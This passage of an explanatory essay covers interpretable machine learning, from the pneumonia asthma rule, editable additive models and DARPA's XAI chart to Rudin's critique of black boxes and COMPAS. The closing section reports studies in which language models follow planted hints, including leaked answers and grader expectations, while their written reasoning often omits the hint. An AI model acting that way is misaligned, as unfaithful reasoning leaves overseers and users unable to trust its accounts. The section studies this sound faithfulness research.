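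For each model, the team selected the patients with the lowest predicted risk and counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, with every model. Across the range tested, from 10% to 60%, the eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a reliable comparison between logistic regression and any other model would need at least 27,000 patients, and typically several hundred thousand.

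The neural network has an advantage on a different score, AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, and 0.86 compared with 0.77 on another set of pneumonia cases. Rich Caruana had been on the original team.

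Neither score is enough to choose a model for a hospital, as the rule learner's results show. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two of its rules: a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. When rules disagreed, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side. The most accurate version classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but it did so by labeling nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died.

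The project's clinicians wanted at least 99% of the "low-risk" group to survive. To achieve this, the team had to weight a death in that group 30 times as heavily as an unnecessary "high-risk" label. The program then classified 35% of patients as low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died. Its accuracy fell to 45%, but it was far better suited to the decision.

### The rule and the network

According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, although doctors would expect the opposite. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admission would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had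 kept their death rate low.

The team's 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as a finding but don't mention the rule, so the story depends on an account that one member co-wrote two decades later. The 2015 paper presents the explanation about intensive care as fact, while later papers that Caruana co-wrote call it a suspicion. The explanation is plausible, but it remains an inference because none of these papers compares the care that asthmatics and other patients received.

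Since the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural network almost certainly had too. The team knew several ways to repair the network, such as removing asthma from the findings or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that an expert could find and change to zero or a positive number.

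In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper et al., 2005), members of the project still argued for seeking the best possible predictions and ever better learning methods. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) made a stronger case for readability, arguing that even with a million patients and an AUC of 0.95, a model is unsafe until a human expert can understand and edit it.

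### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. If *p* is the probability of death, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆).

The left side is the log odds of death, which the paper calls the risk score. β₀ is a baseline that every patient shares, each *x* is one finding, and each *f* is a curve that converts one finding into points to add or subtract. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Here the curves can take almost any shape, because the program builds them from many small decision trees. The team also fitted a version that adds terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of findings, such as age and cancer, and a person can read each of these terms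 as a coloured map.

The program centres every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so a value above zero means a higher risk than average. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C can add a full point, which multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

The curves also reveal oddities in the records. The heart rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the researchers investigated, they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the database had stored both normal and missing values as zero.

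### One patient, before and after

Because the model only adds its terms, an expert can change one without altering the others. As an example, an invented patient is 82, has asthma, and has other findings whose scores add up to zero. The baseline and the age score come from the 2015 paper. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar model of the same patients, and the asthma score of −0.2 comes from that model, so the total is only an illustration.

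| | Original model | Asthma effect removed | Asthma redrawn as a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Asthma | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Other findings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk score | −2.197 | −1.997 | −1.797 |
| Probability of death | 10.0% | 12.0% | 14.2% |

In the original model, the patient's asthma exactly cancels the effect of her age. Removing the asthma effect raises her estimated risk from 10% to 12% and leaves the scores of patients without asthma unchanged. Experts could also edit MYCIN's certainty factors, but changing one rule could alter how much another rule's evidence counted. In this model, removing the asthma effect adds 0.2 to every asthmatic's risk score, regardless of their other conditions.

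Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the term to make asthma a risk, a choice shown in the last column. The expert has to supply the number, much as MYCIN's physicians did, because the records don't show whether it should be +0.2 or +2.

### How much accuracy the readable model gave up

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC scores of their models with those of two opaque models, a random forest and LogitBoost, which each combine many decision trees. They repeated the comparison on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

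| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs beat the better opaque model by 0.008 on pneumonia and trailed it by 0.0002 on readmission. On these two problems, a readable model lost almost no accuracy, which is evidence against a general rule that interpretable models are less accurate. Wang and colleagues later found the same order on the pneumonia data, with 0.853 for an additive model, 0.850 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost and 0.845 for a random forest.

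The comparison omits the neural network that the team had rejected. If the network really led logistic regression by 0.02, it would have scored about 0.86, roughly the same as the additive model. The paper does not return to the other set of pneumonia cases, where the network's lead had been 0.09.

Logistic regression also used coarser data, because medical experts had divided measurements such as age into ranges for it. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its score fell by about 0.01. The entire gap between the two models on pneumonia was 0.014, so the coarse ranges may explain much of it.

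### What reading the model could not fix

The asthma pattern was accurate, but the models estimated how likely a patient was to die with normal hospital care, and a doctor deciding on admission needs to know what would happen without that care. Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthmatics, and every model in the study relied on it, including the ones people could read. Even the recorded clinical findings could reflect treatment, because the database kept the most abnormal values from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital.

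Better data would have helped more than a better model. Ideally, a trial would have assigned patients to hospital or home at random, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. They planned instead to use records that included outpatients, and suggested a trial in which only some doctors would see the predictions. Editing the asthma term is a poor substitute for this evidence, because the invented patient's 12% is neither her risk in hospital nor her risk at home.

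Readability also helps only when a reader notices that something is wrong. The 2015 model predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The original team had missed both problems, although it also had readable models. Other errors would be even harder to spot because the risk curve would move in the expected direction. For example, if patients with very low blood pressure receive intensive treatment, the curve may rise for them, as doctors expect, but still greatly understate the risk for someone left at home.

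This problem gets worse as models grow. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't examine so many carefully, and instead sort the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's score. This explains an individual prediction well, but a dangerous term can go unread until it matters for a patient. XCON's engineers had the same trouble with 6,200 rules, even though the rules were readable.

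Asthma is also correlated with other findings. Suppose, for simplicity, that all asthmatics wheeze and that half of the patients who wheeze have asthma. If an engineer removes asthma from the data and retrains the model, wheezing will take over part of the effect, perhaps −0.1 of the original −0.2. Asthmatics then keep half of the misleading deduction from their risk score, and wheezing patients without asthma get the same deduction, although they never received the special care. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves change in this way when someone adds or removes a correlated finding and retrains the model, but they don't measure the effect for asthma.

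Editing the finished curve without retraining avoids that shift, but the other terms keep whatever part of asthma's effect they had already absorbed. An asthmatic who also has chronic lung disease would still get the risk deduction for the lung disease. Deleting the asthma term doesn't remove asthma from the model, because the database also counted it as one of ten conditions in a patient's "number of diseases".

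### Doctors and data scientists as editors

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer so that experts could edit curves on screen without writing code. It recalculates the model's accuracy after each change, shows which kinds of patient the change affects, and keeps a history so that users can undo edits. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when physicians on the research team used it.

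For the pneumonia model, they set the asthma score to zero, which they called a conservative edit because asthma might actually raise the risk. The age curve dropped sharply after 100, so they changed it to give the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. This edit reduced accuracy by 0.0004 and affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, most of them probably women, since women live longer.

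That figure is weak evidence of whether the edit was right. The tool measures accuracy on the same kind of records that produced the fault, in which asthmatics survived more often, so a good correction for asthma should slightly lower the measured accuracy. To find out whether an edit protects patients, researchers would have to track patients' outcomes after doctors use the edited model.

The second model predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data from 26,564 children. A physician flattened a dip in risk between 103 and 104°F, where doctors may have waited to see whether medicine brought the fever down. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure, accepting that some of those readings were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm was safer than a missed case. The model was trained to predict whether a child had been treated for sepsis,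 not whether the child had it, so it had learned from doctors' past decisions, and the edits moved it towards another doctor's judgement. Wang and colleagues wrote that a large hospital would adapt the edited model for use, but they had no results from patients yet.

People who agree about what a curve means can still disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The model gave slightly worse scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable changing the scores without consulting a finance expert. One participant preferred to retrain a model until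 it learned the expected pattern, because this seemed more objective than altering it by hand.

All seven participants had seen implausible patterns in models at work, and some had to remove them because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants. The group was small and self-selected, recruited through the website of a software library for such models. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards can't prevent harmful or malicious edits, and call for guidelines and further work on auditing edits.

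Editing a model also can't supply the outcomes of patients who stayed at home, and researchers still fit pneumonia models to hospital patients alone. *Integrating the Hospital Frailty Risk Score into Explainable Machine Learning* (2026) used 58,306 hospital stays by older adults in Chile. Its best model, an opaque collection of decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.862. One of the model's five inputs was the length of the hospital stay, which a doctor can't know when deciding whether to admit a patient.

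## The DARPA chart and the dispute over accuracy and interpretability

The readable pneumonia model was almost as accurate as its opaque rivals. In August 2016, a year after Caruana and colleagues published it, the US defence research agency DARPA invited proposals for a programme on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). The invitation included a chart that, unlike the pneumonia result, suggested that better-performing methods are harder to explain. It ranked machine-learning methods by performance on one axis and explainability on the other. Neural networks came first for performance and last for explainability, decision trees were the reverse, and methods such as random forests lay in between.

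The chart was not based on measurements. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha's 2019 account of the project, calls it a "notional graph" of what seems to be an inherent tension. Neither axis has a scale, so a reader can't tell whether a hospital that replaces a neural network with a decision tree should expect to lose one correct diagnosis in a thousand or one in five. Michie and Johnston's 1984 argument didn't quantify the tradeoff either.

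DARPA hoped to avoid giving up either. From May 2017 it funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The teams had three broad strategies:

- **Deep explanation:** change a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or train a second network to put its decisions into words.
- **Interpretable models:** use methods that produce a readable structure from the start, such as lists of rules or models of causes.
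- **Model induction:** treat the finished model as a black box, observe how its answers change with its inputs, and fit a simpler model that imitates it.

The programme tested its systems on people, comparing users who received full, partial or no explanations. Its aim was for users to understand a system's reasons and know how it would behave in future, which covers inspection and prediction. Correction had a lower priority, and DARPA's list of measures includes finding and correcting errors only as "extra credit".

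The programme ended in 2021. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports what one of the eleven teams had learned. Explanations had to fit the particular situation closely, and users formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how a system worked that were often hard to dislodge. The team also found that many programs trained by trial and error seemed to perform very well but were too brittle to explain. This is one team's experience, but it casts doubt on the chart's performance axis as well, since a system can score highly on familiar tests and still fail when conditions change slightly.

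### An older version of the chart

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, had described much the same trade-off fifteen years earlier. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume that a process of a certain form, such as a logistic regression, produced the data, and they estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts. Breiman estimated that algorithmic modellers made up 2% of statisticians, and he argued that data modellers had drawn questionable scientific conclusions.

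Leo Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He thought an accurate algorithmic model could also be more informative than a simple one that fits badly, so statisticians who chose accuracy would not have to settle for knowing less.

An analysis of 155 hepatitis patients shows why he distrusted simple models. A logistic regression identified four of 19 variables as important for survival. Bradley Efron and Persi Diaconis then repeated the selection on 500 random resamples of the same patients, and none of the four appeared in more than 60% of them. A doctor could easily read the original model and still draw the wrong conclusion about which variables matter. Keeping only the four variables also raised the error rate from 17.4% to about 20%.

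Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disputed the dilemma in a published comment on the essay. On one data set, he had found that models using 27 to 36 borrower characteristics all performed equally well. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, retells the exchange and sides with Hoadley, whose result she considers the norm.

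### How often the gap appears

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already become the best-known critic of DARPA's chart. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reprinted it as a "fictional depiction" and argued that no fair experiment would produce such a smooth curve. Comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, for instance, would confuse the effect of the kind of model with the effect of three decades of progress in fitting models.

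Her claim is limited to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, blood pressure and previous arrests. On such data, she argues, complex and simple methods usually perform about equally well once the table is properly prepared. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s and included dispatchers' free-text notes. The methods in that project differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the models improved accuracy much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions that the team could then correct.

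A credit-scoring competition in 2018 gave a similar result. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but an additive model that Rudin helped build performed just as well without needing a separate explanation, and it won one of the prizes. Her examples show that skilled specialists can make readable models competitive, but they don't show how often an ordinary team would manage it.

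*It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 paper by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, compared opaque and readable models on tabular datasets that Rudin's group had not chosen. The tasks were to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing and to identify expensive houses in King County, Washington, for tax inspectors to visit. In both tasks, the overall accuracy of the best opaque model and the best readable one differed by less than 0.01. But the inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so the more important measure was how many of the houses ranked in the top quarter were actually expensive. On that measure, the best opaque model was 7% better than the best readable one.

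This loss of accuracy matters in a setting where inspections are scarce. But the readable models in the test were linear models and ordinary decision trees, which Rudin considers too simple for many problems. Bell and colleagues didn't try additive models like the one for pneumonia, or decision trees optimised as a whole. Their result shows that the usual readable models can be less accurate on tabular data, but a better readable model might have closed the gap.

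### When an explanation describes a different model

Rudin most strongly criticized DARPA's third strategy, fitting a simple model that imitates a black box. If the imitation always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the black box in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still give false reasons for them. In an invented example, a secret model flags 100 of 200 people because they have four or more arrests. Of those 100 people, 90 live in the north of the city, and 90 of the other 100 live in the south. The explanation "the model flags people from the north" agrees with the model for 180 of the 200, or 90%. But users who believe it will wrongly expect the model to stop flagging someone who moves south, and they may try to correct the model by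 deleting addresses from the data, which will change nothing.

Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems not to be linear. A linear model could therefore need race to match the scores even if COMPAS never used it. Her point is about how the score is calculated and doesn't settle whether it treats people fairly.

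Explanations of image classifications have a different weakness. A common kind, the saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer, but doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a husky, one giving the evidence that it is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute, and they look almost identical.

Her argument is weaker for explanations of single decisions, as one of her own examples shows. A lending model might contain hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades". If an applicant meets one of them, that ground is a complete and faithful explanation of the refusal, although it is far shorter than the model. MYCIN's answers to "why?" were faithful in the same way. Such explanations are possible because both systems consist of separate rules, unlike a neural network.

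### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's best-known comparison sets COMPAS against a rule list from CORELS, a program she helped to develop. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
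4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list looks like a small expert system from the 1970s, but CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list with the lowest value of

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, each additional rule must reduce the errors by at least one percentage point. Suppose a three-rule list gets 34% of cases wrong and a ten-rule list gets 30% wrong. Their totals are 0.37 and 0.40, so the program prefers the shorter one. If λ were 0.001, the totals would be 0.343 and 0.310, and it would prefer the longer one. CORELS can prove that no other list does better by this measure. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let the program finish in under a minute on the Broward data.

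COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and the courts pay for a licence. According to Rudin, COMPAS and the shorter model have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions in Broward County, both for people who were arrested and for those who were not. COMPAS's longer form also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

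COMPAS is secret but not especially complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. A three-rule list that matches COMPAS therefore doesn't show that simple models can match the best complex machine learning. Rudin cites other studies in which simple and complex methods predicted reoffending about equally well, and these are more relevant to DARPA's chart.

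CORELS also had an advantage because it fitted its rules to records from Broward County, whereas the designers of COMPAS had not built their score around that county. Its rule list might therefore do worse elsewhere. Even if the two models are equally accurate, both may be too inaccurate for deciding who goes to prison. Both also predict arrests, which depend on police activity as well as the person's behavior.

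COMPAS ranks people by risk, which a yes-or-no list can't do. For this, Rudin offers a points system, also fitted by a program, that adds or subtracts a point for each of five facts about a person's age and arrests. A total of −1 means an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 means a 95.3% risk.

The list's main advantage is that people can dispute its individual rules. It predicts that a 20-year-old man with no record will be arrested, but it stops predicting this when he turns 21. A judge who finds this absurd, or who objects to treating men and women differently, can see which rule to reject. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know that they have to account for it themselves.

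### Why many models can be equally good

Breiman noticed that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Rudin argues that when the set is large, it probably includes an interpretable model.

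In an invented example, 400 people leave prison, 100 in each of four groups. Within two years, the police arrest 70 of the young people with a long record, 52 of the young people with a short record, 49 of the older people with a long record and 20 of the older people with a short record. The middle column of the table shows how many of the 400 people each rule gets wrong. The last column shows the same count for a case without chance, in which the police arrest everyone who is either young or has a long record, but not both, and nobody else.

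| Predict arrest if the person | Errors when chance matters | Errors without chance |
|---|---|---|
| is young | 147 | 200 |
| is young or has a long record | 149 | 100 |
| is young and has a long record | 151 | 300 |
| has a long record | 153 | 200 |
| has exactly one of the two features | 189 | 0 |

In the middle column, the error counts of four rules differ by at most six, or 1.5% of the people, and two of those rules use only one fact about each person. No rule based on these two features could predict much better, because people with identical records later behave differently. In the last column, one rule makes no errors and the next best makes 100. The perfect rule is short, but if the outcome depended on thousands of features in an equally intricate way, there might be no short rule with similar accuracy.

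Rudin's 2025 essay gives the general argument in two steps. First, cases with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. This noise makes complicated models perform worse on new data, so builders move to simpler kinds of model, many of which turn out about equally good. Second, if every model close to a good complicated one is also good, and simple models are spread densely enough that one always imitates it closely, then some simple model is good too.

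The argument fails if either condition does. The set of good models may be small when the outcome follows exactly from the inputs, and a large set may contain no readable model if simple models are much less accurate than complicated ones. Even when both conditions hold, someone has to find the simple model, and Rudin acknowledges that this can be computationally hard and require expertise that many organisations lack.

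The first and fourth rules in the table are almost equally accurate, but they disagree about 200 of the 400 people. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model they find most sensible without losing accuracy. But for a prisoner in one of the two disputed groups, that choice decides the outcome, and there is no basis for it in the accuracy figures. An opaque model contains the same arbitrariness, though it is harder to see.

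### What people do with a readable model

Rudin's argument concerns the models, but Bell and colleagues also tested whether they help the people who use them. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one readable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one opaque random forest. Some saw the forest with an added explanation of how each feature had affected the case in front of them.

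Participants had to predict the model's answer for a new student or house, then name the feature that had the most influence on the model. The researchers found no significant difference between readable and opaque models on either task. People also rated the readable models as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top was the most important, which was not always true.

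This is a reason not to assume that a decision tree is easy to understand, but it is weak evidence that an opaque model is just as easy. All participants received a summary of which features mattered overall, so even the "black box" came with some information about how it worked. Predicting a yes-or-no answer may also take little more than common sense, since any teacher would expect a model to flag a student who has failed before. Bell and colleagues add that some participants misunderstood the question about the most important feature.

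Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran larger and more tightly controlled experiments. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight features, but its rounded predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every version, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

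The clear two-feature model started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this formula were the best at predicting the model's answers. They did not follow its advice more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although accepting the advice would have made their estimates better.

The researchers then showed all participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers ran three more experiments to find out why.

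| Experiment | People | What changed | Did the clear formula make people correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

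The numbers in the formula most likely distracted people from the odd apartment. A warning removed the effect, and so did asking people to study the apartment first. People who saw a clear formula with eight features were the worst at predicting the model's output, and in the first two experiments their price estimates were also the least accurate. In the experiments with noughts and crosses, an accurate explanation had also made some players worse.

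The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and doctors or judges who use one model for years might behave differently. The experiments also show a benefit of readable models that is missing from the results table. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could predict which apartment the model would misprice because they had read its formula and noticed how much it added for bathrooms. Showing users the same formula made them less likely to catch the error. The pneumonia researchers had also found the asthma problem by examining a model in advance. A readable model therefore seems most valuable to people who have time to examine it, and its daily users may need a warning about unusual cases more than they need the formula.

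### Tables, images and text in 2025 and 2026

Rudin wrote in 2025 that researchers had long since found no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on a vast set of problems with tabular data. In her view, additive models and small optimised trees are enough for most of these problems, and complex neural networks have made little difference where outcomes are noisy. Most of the work she cites is by her own group. Not all other researchers have accepted her view. *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* (2023) describes the trade-off as the common belief while noting her dissent. The best model in the Chilean pneumonia study of 2026 was still opaque.

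The evidence is strong enough to reject DARPA's chart as a general law for tabular data, but there is sometimes a gap in accuracy, as with the King County houses. Rudin's milder proposal for regulation fits this situation well. It would require an organisation that introduces a black box for important decisions to report how accurate readable models were on the same task, so that others could judge whether the difference justified the secrecy or complexity. Her stronger proposal would forbid the black box whenever a readable model performed as well.

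Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains in accuracy on images, but she argues that designers can still build some interpretability into them. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These comparisons produce the answer, so they faithfully explain that step. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But it also learns what counts as similar, so a person can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether it responded to their colour, texture or lighting.

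That difference could matter in medicine. Researchers found that a network reading chest X-rays relied on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. Rudin believes that either an interpretable model or an explanation added afterwards would have exposed this. A misleading pattern in lung texture would be much harder to spot than a highlighted word.

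Text is the hardest case for her position, and her account is not entirely convincing. She treats language, like images, as a noise-free problem where only very complex models do well. But language models learn by predicting the next word, and most sentences can continue in several ways, so the task is noisy by her own definition. Her earlier distinction between tables and raw data fits better. A table's columns already mean something to people, whereas a model for text or images has to construct its own features from words or pixels. The readable models in this dispute all start from features that people have already named. Apart from early attempts to train sparser networks, people who want to know why a language model gave an answer must still rely mainly on explanations produced afterwards, which may not reflect how the model reached it.

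## Language models as expert advisers

A language model covers many fields, whereas each earlier expert system covered one. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 300 exam questions from 57 academic subjects, and the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, answered 91.9% correctly. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and they scored between 86% and 92%. Such exams are easier than real consultations because they provide a short list of possible answers, which INTERNIST-I never had, but no rule-based system covered nearly as many subjects.

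A language model first learns to predict the next word, and its developers then train it further to give useful answers. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another, rather than in rules written by people. The largest models have more than a trillion weights.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor can ask why one diagnosis is more likely than another and get a fluent reply in as much detail as she wants, which resembles the explanation facility that physicians wanted in 1981. MYCIN answered "why?" by printing the rule its engine was using, whereas a language model generates its reasoning one word after another, like any other text, with no guarantee that it reports what determined the answer.

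### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers usually don't know the true reason for a model's answer, so they supply one. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
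4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Some models might have switched by chance. The version in *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint and by leaving out the list of options.

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length isn't a sign of openness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

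Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the question changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the total. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was almost unrelated to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 39% of cases in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young's hints were more explicit, the developer may have updated the model, and the two studies probably differed in what they counted as an acknowledgement. This last difference matters a great deal. Young scored every case in two ways. One method searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning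 depended on the hint or merely mentioned it.

| What the hint said | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by keywords first | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's data tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
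| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

By the first method, models are more open about an expert's opinion than about any other kind of hint, but by the second, only one kind scores lower. This is probably because models often name the professor in their reasoning and then give an argument that doesn't seem to depend on his opinion. A single percentage for how faithful a model's reasoning is therefore means little unless researchers say what they counted as faithful.

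A user may read only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. Young's keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. But a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, so brevity could explain much of the gap.

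### Medical advice and other people's opinions

Afolabi and colleagues added a blunt hint, "The correct answer is option B", to their medical questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor who mentions her own suspicion when asking for advice might get the same suspicion back, supported by medical reasons that look independent.

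An ordinary remark may have a smaller effect than something that resembles an answer key, because it carries less authority. But *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that unsupported suggestions sway models even when the prompt attributes them to a dog. It measures the effect in log odds, the scale of the pneumonia risk score, and finds that the average effect is fairly constant unless the model is already nearly sure one way or the other. For instance, a hint worth one point on this scale would raise an option's probability from 20% to about 40%, or from 50% to 73%.

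Afolabi and colleagues also removed single reasoning steps from the prompt and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, and they take this as evidence that the stated steps often don't determine the answer. This result is weaker than the one with hints, because a sound argument may still hold without any one of its steps. Over all the questions, removing steps slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but this compares two rates, and the rate of improvement covers only the 8 to 14 questions per model that the model had first got wrong.

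Correct answers don't guarantee good explanations. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 medical exam questions and found that a model's reasoning often had less causal influence on its answer when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. A hospital that tests only accuracy would not detect this. A plausible cause is that a model can answer a familiar question without the reasoning.

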